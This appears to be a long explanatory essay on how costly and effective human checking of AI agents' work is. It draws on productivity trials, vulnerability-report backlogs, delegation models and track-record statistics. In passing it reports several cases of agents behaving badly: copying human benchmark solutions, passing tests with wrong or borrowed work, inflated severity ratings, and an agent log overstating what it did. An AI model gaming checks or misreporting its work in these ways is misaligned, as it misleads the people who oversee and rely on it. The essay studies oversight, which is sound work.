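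Hiding a random third of the tests from the agent won't help catch a mistake in a case that none of the tests cover, such as the $100 order. Tests that someone else writes separately, based on the program's purpose, are more likely to cover it. Hidden tests also lose most of their value after enough rounds, because the agent learns something about them each time it finds out whether it passed.

Removing the answers also helps. Some agents have solved benchmark problems by finding the human solution, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls solution contamination. Before testing a model, Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the real fix. Such precautions cost little per task once they are in place.

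Other false passes are found only when someone who knows what the work is for looks at it. More games would not have revealed that Astra's chess came from Stockfish, nor would more proof checking reveal that the bank's theorem was about the wrong kind of number. METR's maintainers found broken code in changes that had passed every test.

Both remedies add to verification cost. Suppose each of the 69 patches that passed the better tests would take two hours to write by hand. The figures that follow are again invented.

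| Stage | Right patches left | Wrong patches left | Share right | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 57 | 12 | 83% | None |
| Separately written hidden tests | 54 | 6 | 90% | 5 hours to write |
| A person reads what is left, 20 minutes each | 54 | 2 | 96% | 20 hours |

Together, the two extra stages take 25 hours for 100 patches, or 15 minutes per patch. That is an eighth of the time needed to write a patch by hand, so delegation can still save plenty of time. But each error takes longer to remove at the second stage than at the first. The hidden tests take five hours to write and wrongly reject three good patches, which take another six hours to redo. They remove six wrong patches, at just under two hours each. The reader removes four more, at five hours each. Reading is worthwhile only if a wrong patch that slips through would do more than five hours' worth of damage.

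## How much does human checking cost in practice, and how well does it work?

The last example used invented figures for how long people spend checking AI output and what share of its errors they catch. Researchers have measured both, though rarely in the same study.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

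Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their own impressions were therefore a poor guide to whether using AI saved time.

The researchers also labelled screen recordings to see where the time went. With AI allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Since these tasks took 19% longer than they would have without AI, the reviewing and cleanup took roughly 11% of the time needed to do the work without AI.

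The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The 9% leaves out some of the checking, because the trial labeled testing and debugging separately and did not count the time colleagues spent reviewing the finished changes.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 in which 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, worked on over 800 tasks.

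| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

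*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is some evidence that people can tell beforehand which tasks are suitable for AI. But agents have improved a great deal since late 2025, so neither trial measures how much time they save now.

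People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

### Work for the next person

METR timed the person doing the task, but a firm also pays whoever reviews the work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data come from ordinary work rather than a randomized trial, so AI may not explain all of the growth.

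Review times can rise because people read more slowly or because changes wait longer in a queue. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a day and receives an average of eight. If the changes arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives an average time from submission to approval of 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If agents raise arrivals to 9.5 a day, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days. The team submits about a fifth more work and waits four times as long for approval, although the reviewer spends no more time on each change. If more than ten changes arrive each day, the queue keeps growing until the reviewer gets help or starts skimming.

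The evidence on documents is weaker. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to correct or complete. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) puts the cost of this rework at $9 million a year. That total depends on how many people a company employs, so it isn't a measure of the cost per document.

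In a study cited in Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, about 40% of workslop went between peers, 18% went from staff to their managers, and 16% came from managers or people above them. *AI Debt* compares this kind of work to a loan that someone other than the borrower often has to repay.

Recipients can't easily tell which documents to distrust. Matthias Fahn and Jin Li point out that length and polish used to be rough signs of effort, but AI now makes both easy to produce. They call the extra attention that readers must give an "evaluation tax".

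An employee can therefore save time by delegating while the firm as a whole loses time. If the employee saves an hour by sending out an unchecked report, and three colleagues each spend 25 minutes working out what is wrong with it, the firm loses a net 15 minutes.

### Why is checking different from doing?

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people generally know when something they are creating is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. Like the lawyer searching for missing cases, the checker has no obvious point at which to stop, and must correct any error they find and then check again.

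Feigh calls this the "verification burden" and links the term to a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. Feigh says the burden includes the strain of remaining responsible for work that a machine has partly taken over, a problem the engineer David Woods described in 1985. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) predicts that the burden will be lighter in software engineering because of automated tests, but the Faros figures suggest that people still have plenty to review even with tests.

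Feigh also cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read. Other research has found that people are more likely to believe text that is easy to read, which can mislead someone checking an agent's work when its wrong answers are written as well as its right ones.

Psychologists studied these problems in automated systems long before AI agents existed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the people who now supervise it lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies described automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it is usually right. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than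 common ones.

A checker's complacency can cancel part of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent gets 20 of every 100 results wrong and a checker catches 60% of the errors, so eight get through. A better agent gets only five wrong, but the checker has grown used to good work and catches 30%, so 3.5 get through. The agent's errors fall by 75%, but the errors that get through fall by only 56%.

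### How many errors do people catch?

Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent. Depending on the task, the agent returned correct code, code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

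Many of them did check the code, but some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they examined a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, who similarly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

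In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

If 60% of an agent's work is right, reviewers at these rates would approve 90% of the right work and 56% of the wrong work, so 71% of what they approve would be right. The better tests in the patch example raised the same 60% to 83%. Judging teaching is partly a matter of opinion, so experts may do better on work with clearer errors.

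In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, although the participants could inspect each step and take over at any time. In a food-ordering task, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

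Warning people about AI errors has had mixed results. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students checked the summaries significantly more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked the mathematics.

Effort also doesn't make up for missing expertise. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that people who don't know what a good result looks like can't judge the one they have and may not realise when something has gone wrong.

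### When do explanations help?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an agent's explanation of how it reached an answer helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

In the case of the customer who paid some of 40 invoices, if the agent lists invoices that add up to the payment, a person can check the total in a minute. If the agent instead explains that it considered the due dates and the customer's usual habits, the explanation may be true and sensible, but the person still doesn't know whether the amounts match. Feigh cites a study in which an AI system's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed the most help.

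Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of presenting an agent's finished work. People found the most errors when shown a summary of the task's requirements and how the agent had addressed them, and the fewest when shown a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

The researchers then built a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. With only 12 participants, the test could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

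### The Glasswing backlog

Security flaws should be a good case for delegation, because an agent that finds one can often supply a way to reproduce it. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find such flaws with its Claude models, and keeps a public record of those in open-source software. A model flags a possible flaw, and an outside security firm may try to reproduce it and judge how serious it is. The software's maintainers then decide whether the report is right and release a fix.

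The table compares figures for 22 May, from Openwall (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with Anthropic's count on 2 November.

| Stage | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number of reported flaws waiting for a patch tripled over that period. Claude produced about 28 new candidate flaws for every additional patch. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates, and Anthropic (2026) calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step".

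VulnCheck, a security company, counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Anthropic counts 629 fixes, which according to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Between September and November, VulnCheck reported 15 additional fixes, while Anthropic's count rose from 421 to 629. Both companies have an interest in the result, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model that finds them. On either count, well over 4,000 reported flaws have no recorded fix.

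The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and it may not apply to unreviewed candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without having the firms check them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. This gets reports out faster by leaving the maintainers to do the checking.

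Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he had examined 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. One project's results can't show how accurate the other reports are, but Stenberg still had to spend time ruling out each false report.

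Maintainers can't rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide what to read first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Checking doesn't account for the whole backlog, because maintainers also have to write, test and release each fix. But better evidence may help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, which checks each finding and attaches evidence maintainers can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is Cornelißen's own count, and the flaws may have been easier to fix, but the result fits Fok and Weld's argument.

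### Is there a usual ratio of checking to doing?

The evidence doesn't support a fixed ratio of checking time to production time. GDPval's graders took 27% as long to review a result as an expert needed to produce one, while programmers in METR's first trial spent about 11% of the time the work took without AI on reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The graders were judging finished documents, whereas the programmers were reading suggestions as they worked, and the 11% excludes testing and colleagues' reviews.

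These figures also measure the time people spent, which may be less than the time needed to check the work to the required standard. Suppose a client needs reviewers to catch 90% of errors, but each catches only 44%, as in *EduPanel*. If they miss errors independently, the client would need four reviewers. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, four reviews would take 436 minutes, longer than the 404 minutes an expert needs to do the task by hand, though the expert's work would need checking too. Reviewers also tend to miss the same subtle errors, so four might not be enough.

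## How much checking is worth doing, and when is it skipped?

When a thorough check would take longer than the task itself, people usually do a lighter one or none. This can be a mistake or the best choice.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple way to tell. Its example is a draft brief with nine financial figures. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27 minutes. An error that gets through costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every figure is therefore worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of such drafts contain an error. In general, a check is worth doing if

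cost of the check < chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided

This condition leaves out the time needed to write the brief by hand, because once the agent has delivered a draft, that time matters only if someone has to redo the work. The study tested its predictions on AI reviewers, not people. At a stated error rate of 5%, where a full check is slightly better than none, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of trials.

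### Choosing whether to delegate and how much to check

In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: d, the probability of delegating the task, and s, the effort put into checking. The worker gets a share P of tasks right by hand, and the agent gets a share A right. Checking with effort s catches an error with probability φ(s), which starts at zero and rises more and more slowly. After catching an error, the worker redoes the task and again succeeds with probability P. The overall chance of success is

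(1 − d)P + dA + d(1 − A)φ(s)P

The three terms cover manual work, results the agent got right, and errors the worker caught and fixed.

Manual work costs C and checking costs K(s), while the agent costs almost nothing to run. G is how much more a success is worth to the worker than a failure. Delegating a task instead of doing it by hand then changes the worker's payoff by

C − (P − A)G + (1 − A)φ(s)(PG − C) − K(s)

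The worker avoids the manual work but loses (P − A)G if the agent is less reliable. The third term is the gain from catching errors, and the last is the cost of checking for them.

This sum doesn't depend on d, so delegating half the time earns half as much as delegating every time. The worker should delegate every task of this kind if the sum is positive and none if it is negative. A tiny difference in skill can therefore determine whether someone should delegate all of these tasks or none.

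The table applies the formula to four workers. It uses values from an example by Huang and colleagues, in which P is 75%, A is 65%, G is 14 and the most thorough check costs 1.

| Worker | Cost by hand | Best choice | Agent errors caught | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, can't check | 2 | Delegate without checking | None | 65% |
| Fast, can't check | 1 | Work by hand | Not applicable | 75% |
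| Fast, fair at checking | 1 | Delegate and check | 35% | 74% |
| Fast, good at checking | 1 | Delegate and check | 45% | 77% |

The third worker only just prefers to delegate, and someone slightly worse at checking would do every task by hand. This worker delegates every task and puts about three quarters of the maximum effort into checking. The results are slightly less reliable than manual work, but the worker saves just enough effort to make up for it.

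The jump is sharpest because the model has no cost of switching between methods. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with the square of d, some workers delegated part of the time, but the three ways of working remained.

### Why a better agent can lead to worse work

If the agent's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the fast worker who can't check starts delegating, and the worker's success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Delegating saves 1 unit of effort. Before the improvement, it also lost ten percentage points of reliability, worth 1.4, so the worker didn't delegate. Now it loses only five points, worth 0.7, which is less than the effort saved.

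This leaves the worker better off and the employer worse off. In the same example, the employer values a success 26 more than a failure and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. It loses 1.3 from the extra failures and saves 0.3 on effort. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, because the worker is neither careless nor mistaken about the agent.

The problem would go away if the agent improved further. This worker starts delegating when the agent's success rate passes about 68%, so the work is less reliable than before only until that rate reaches 75%.

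The employer could also make the worker bear more of the loss from failure. With the agent at 70%, the worker would return to manual work if G rose above 20, since the five-point drop in success rate would then outweigh the effort saved. If workers are able to check, the employer can reward checking directly, provided it can observe how much they do. Tight deadlines encourage unchecked delegation, because they can rule out both manual work and careful checking. Workers who overestimate the agent also delegate more than they would if they knew its true success rate.

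### One clinician's X-rays

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician from Collab-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray diagnoses. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician got 17 of 38 cases right (44.7%). With AI, the clinician got 15 right (39.5%), and the AI system alone got 14 right (36.8%).

The clinician took an average of 172.5 time units alone and longer with AI. Huang and colleagues subtract an assumed amount for the part of the extra time they attribute to reading the AI output and entering results. That leaves 116.8 units, so the apparent time saving comes from the adjustment. Under their model, the clinician would have spent 106.7 of those units on checking and caught 9.3% of the AI system's errors. The 9.3% depends on a difference of one correct case (15 instead of 14), and one more would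 have doubled it.

They also left out the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI diagnosis. In the model, checking can only remove errors, but a real checker can also introduce them.

With these figures, the clinician's best choice in the model is to work without AI. Delegating saves about 56 time units, but the lower accuracy is equivalent to losing about 245. The exercise shows how to fit the model to data but doesn't test whether people behave as the model predicts. In their conference presentation, Huang and colleagues list measuring these effects in real workplaces as future work.

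### When other people bear the errors

Like a worker, a firm can delegate too much if others, such as its customers or the public, bear most of the harm. Catalini and colleagues divide tasks into four zones by whether an agent can do the task for less than a human's wage, and whether checking the work costs less than the most anyone would pay to have it checked.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
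|---|---|---|
| Agent costs less than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Agent costs more than a person | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power increases the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply. Some of these tasks fall in the runaway risk zone, where agents can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to check it. Suppose people can afford to check half of the tasks that agents can do cheaply and half of the rest. If the share that agents can do cheaply rises from 40% to 80%, the runaway risk zone grows from 20% of all tasks to 40%.

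Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger as a "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. In this example, the gap starts at minus ten percentage points, even though a fifth of tasks are already in the runaway risk zone. They acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the risk comes from the size of the zone.

Firms have a reason to use agents in that zone. Suppose an agent's result has a 2% chance of containing an error that does $5,000 of harm, so an unchecked result does $100 of harm on average. A $40 check that catches 80% of the errors prevents $80 of harm on average and is worth doing. But if the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, the $40 check saves it only $20, so the firm makes more by skipping the check. The check saves the firm more than it costs only if the firm bears more than half the harm.

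In the model by Catalini and colleagues, a firm spends more on checking until an extra dollar prevents only a dollar of the harm it is liable for. It spends more if it has greater liability or more agents, and less if its agents are better aligned with what people want. With no liability, its spending falls to the minimum. Strict liability and compulsory insurance raise spending by making the firm pay for more of the harm. Checking can also produce tools and safety knowledge that help other firms, which is another reason each firm checks less than would be best for everyone.

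These conclusions aren't equally well supported. Catalini and colleagues take wages and the growth of computing power as given, and assume a formula in which checking costs depend on feedback delay and human experience. They then derive that agents can eventually do every task cheaply while the share people can check stays limited. But in the formula, more computing power doesn't make human checking cheaper, so they have largely assumed the widening gap. (They treat AI checkers separately.) The effect of liability requires only that firms care about profit and that spending on checks prevents harm. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how much real work is in the runaway risk zone.

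### Who will do the checking later?

People learn to judge work partly by doing it. Catalini and colleagues argue that if agents take over junior work, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check what agents produce. They call this the "missing junior loop".

In their simplified model, experience grows with practice and a fixed share of it fades each year. Suppose people spend 60% of their time on routine work and lose 10% of their experience a year. Experience then settles at 0.6/0.1, or 6 units. If agents reduce routine work to 20% of people's time, experience eventually falls to 2 units, and each check costs three times as much at the same wage. Half of that decline would take about seven years, so a firm could save money on junior staff for a long time before its checking noticeably suffered.

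Simulated practice could make up the difference. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), which summarises Catalini's argument, suggests that practising with AI could compress years of work experience into months. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because an agent could learn to do any task that a simulation reproduces perfectly.

The argument assumes that automation reduces human practice. It counts routine work and simulated practice as sources of experience, but not checking agents' work, even though a junior lawyer who reviews 200 agent-written memos a year would presumably learn something from them. In an extension of the model, wages rise faster than experience, so more experienced checkers cost more per check. Losing experience would then make checks cheaper, which reverses the last step of the argument.

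Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced people's work instead of assisting with it. This supports the claim that firms need fewer beginners, but it doesn't show a decline in checking ability, which the model predicts would take years to appear.

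### When can someone stop checking every result?

The simplest case is work where errors do little harm. Suppose an agent sorts documents into folders and misfiles 5% of them, and finding a misfiled document takes an extra minute. The average loss is three seconds per document, so checking each one isn't worthwhile if it takes longer than that.

Making errors reversible can do the same for riskier work. An agent that deletes the wrong files can do a lot of damage, but if the files stay recoverable for 30 days and someone notices the mistake in that time, the only loss is usually the time needed to restore them.

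For large volumes of similar work, a firm can check a sample. Catalini and colleagues consider this inevitable, since the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of experts. Checking a random 100 of 1,000 results finds about a tenth of the errors at best. The sample's main use is to estimate the error rate, so that the firm can decide whether to check the other 900.

Experts can catch more errors by concentrating on doubtful results. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes methods that use a confidence score for each AI decision to choose which ones an expert reviews. They keep the share of errors that nobody reviews below a chosen limit even if the confidence scores are poor, though poor scores lead to more reviews. In experiments that included data labelling, the methods needed substantially less human review than the alternatives.

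*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses a pilot, in which experts evaluate the agent's answers, to choose the rule that releases the most answers unchecked while keeping their error rate within a set limit. The method allows a small chance, also set in advance, that this rule breaks the limit. As with any track record, the guarantee covers only tasks like those in the pilot.

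### How long a track record is enough?

If an agent's error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

The table gives the number of checks needed, all without finding an error. The last column uses GDPval's average review time.

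| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Total time at 10 minutes each | Total time at 109 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 10 hours | 109 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 50 hours | 545 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours | 5,450 hours |

The 5,450 hours in the last row are nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Finding one error in those 3,000 checks would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

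The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 5% error rate takes about 75 reviews if reviewers catch 80% of errors, and about 120 if they catch half. If reviewers caught 44% of errors, as experts did in *EduPanel*, ruling out a 0.1% error rate would take about 6,800 reviews instead of 3,000.

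*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single review of each result generally can't establish the true error rate if nobody knows how many errors the reviewers miss. One remedy is to test the reviewers on examples for which experts have already established the right answer. Reviewers may also grow complacent during a long run of good results. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

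A clean record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. Suppose a firm finds no errors in 3,000 invoices, of which 2,900 are in dollars and 100 are in foreign currencies. It can be confident that the overall error rate is below 0.1% for that mixture, but only that the rate for foreign-currency invoices is below 3%. If the firm expands abroad and half its invoices are then in foreign currencies, the 0.1% figure no longer applies.

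A firm also has to restart the count when it switches to a new model. At 50 checks a day, reaching 3,000 takes 60 working days. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so a firm that began with GPT-5.4 would still have been counting when GPT-5.5 came out. The new model may make fewer errors overall, but the old checks can't rule out that it makes more on this firm's work. The firm could keep using the old model for as long as it is available, or treat the old record as encouraging evidence about the new one, but it can't apply the old 95% limit to the new model.

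Even when the model and tasks stay the same, it makes sense to keep checking a few results in case something changes. Suppose a firm checks a random 5% of results and the error rate jumps from 0.1% to 2%. If its checkers catch every error they see, the agent will produce an average of 1,000 results, about 20 of them wrong, before a check finds an error.

People may check an AI system's work less over time without measuring how often it is wrong. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists who used an AI system to look for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the embolisms the system flagged, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned when the system was right or were looking less carefully.

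### What is left of the strong form?

In the model by Huang and colleagues, delegating without checking beats manual work whenever C is greater than (P − A)G. That condition doesn't include the cost of checking. If the agent is at least as reliable as the worker, unchecked delegation is better however hard the work is to check. The strong form is therefore wrong as a general rule about costs, though refuting it in practice would take a documented case, not just a model.

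Finding out how reliable an agent is still requires checking, but the cost can be small when the work is done in bulk. Suppose a firm needs 100,000 similar results, each taking as long to check as to produce. Checking 3,000 of them adds only 3% to the average cost of a result, so delegation can save money even though delegating a single result and checking it would save nothing.

The strong form holds up better for unusual, high-stakes work that nobody can undo. A lawyer advising on a one-off merger doesn't have 3,000 similar mergers to learn from, and a serious error could cost far more than the time saved is worth. The lawyer has to check that particular piece of work, so delegating it is worthwhile only if it still saves enough time after the check.

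## What if errors show only months or years later?

A firm can build a track record for an agent only if it finds out which results were wrong. An error in an invoice shows up when the supplier's statement arrives, but nobody knows whether a ten-year investment plan was sound until long after the agent wrote it. Feedback delay is the time between delivering the work and learning whether it was correct.

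Suppose an agent completes 200 tasks a week and each outcome takes 26 weeks to appear. By the time the firm learns how the first tasks turned out, it has 5,200 results in use. If 2% are wrong, that is 104 errors. If outcomes appeared after one working day, the firm would have only 40 results in use, with fewer than one error on average.

Stopping the agent at that point doesn't fix the results already in use. The firm can recheck all 5,200, which takes 2,600 hours at half an hour each, or wait another 26 weeks for the rest of the errors to surface. The cause of a bad outcome is also harder to trace by then, because other people have built on the work and something else may be responsible.

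The lesson may also come too late to use, because after 26 weeks the firm may well have switched to a newer model. The delay affects the agent's developer too, since it can't train a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet.

### Is waiting a cost in itself?

Catalini and colleagues put the delay directly into their formula for the cost of checking one result:

verification cost = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the expert's experience. The delay can be milliseconds, as with a compiler error, or years, as with a venture capital investment. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them.

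If the formula is applied literally, a 26-week delay counts as 1,040 working hours, or $156,000 at $150 an hour. The check would cost the same as one hour of review only if S were 1,040, meaning that one hour of the expert's judgment replaced 1,040 hours of waiting.

The expert doesn't spend those hours checking. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by treating the delay as a "duration of liability", during which the expert answers for an error that nobody has found. But waiting is not the same as being liable, and even liability doesn't always grow in proportion to time. The table shows four invented cases.

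| What happens during the delay | Cost at 26 weeks | Cost at 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a $1,000 result until the verdict, and money earns 5% a year | $24 | $48 |
| One wrong result does $50 of harm a week | $1,300 | $2,600 |
| One wrong result does $5,000 of harm whenever it comes to light | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| An agent adds four wrong results a week, each doing $50 of harm a week | $67,600 | $270,400 |

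The cost of an idle wait is nearly proportional to its length, but it is small and does not depend on an expert's wage. The harm from a badly worded will, for example, is fixed, because the heirs lose the same house whether its author dies after two years or twenty. In the last row, doubling the delay quadruples the harm, because there are twice as many wrong results and each has been in use for twice as long on average. The formula therefore understates the effect of delay when an agent keeps repeating a mistake.

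The formula also leaves out the size of the possible loss. Two results with the same delay and the same expert cost the same to verify, even if an error in one would lose $100 and an error in the other $10 million.

Delayed errors are a reason against delegating to an agent when the firm knows less about the agent's past results than about a person's, or when the agent produces so much more work that one mistake spreads further. The delay alone is not a reason, because human work has delayed errors too.

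### How long do flaws in code stay hidden?

Code can pass its tests within seconds and still contain a security flaw that nobody notices for years. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues studied 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects. They estimated that a flaw stays in the code for about four years on average. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL.

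The flaws' lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means an old flaw that is still hidden is as likely to be found in the next year as a new one. With an average lifetime of four years, 78% of flaws are still hidden after one year and 37% after four, so a year of trouble-free use is weak evidence that code is secure.

Most ordinary bugs surface sooner. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Half were found within about eight months, but 13.5% took more than five years. A developer fixing another bug introduced a memory leak that lasted 19 years. Reproducing it required running one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

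Recent bugs seem to be found much faster partly because a bug from 2022 can't yet have a ten-year lifetime. Qu considers the share found within a year a fairer measure. Among bugs found so far, that share rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022, but the 2022 figure will fall as more bugs from that year are found. The 0% probably also reflects how developers recorded fixes at the time.

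The same problem affects counts of flaws in AI-written code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traced 78 published security flaws to AI-written code between May 2025 and March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from six in January to 35 in March. If such flaws took four years on average to surface, only about 12% of the flaws agents introduced during a year would surface by the end of that year.

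AI may also shorten the delay before errors are found. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that an internal model helped find in EDK II, the software that starts up most servers. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had revised the code four times and that auditors and automated tests had missed the flaw. The fix could still take months to reach machines in use.

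Once an error shows, fixing it takes more time. *SoK* (2026), a study of operating-system bugs, found that kernel bugs took a median of 35 days and a mean of 138 from first crash to fix. For bugs from 2019 onwards, the median has stayed at about three weeks, even though tools for finding bugs have improved. Some fixes are also incomplete. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that Linux kernel developers usually notice an incomplete security fix after 50 to 200 days, but one took 1,564 days.

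### Is AI-written code harder to change later?

Correct code can also turn out to be hard to change a year later. Researchers have tested this without waiting, by giving an agent the next change from a project's history and comparing how well it makes that change in human-written and AI-written versions of the code.

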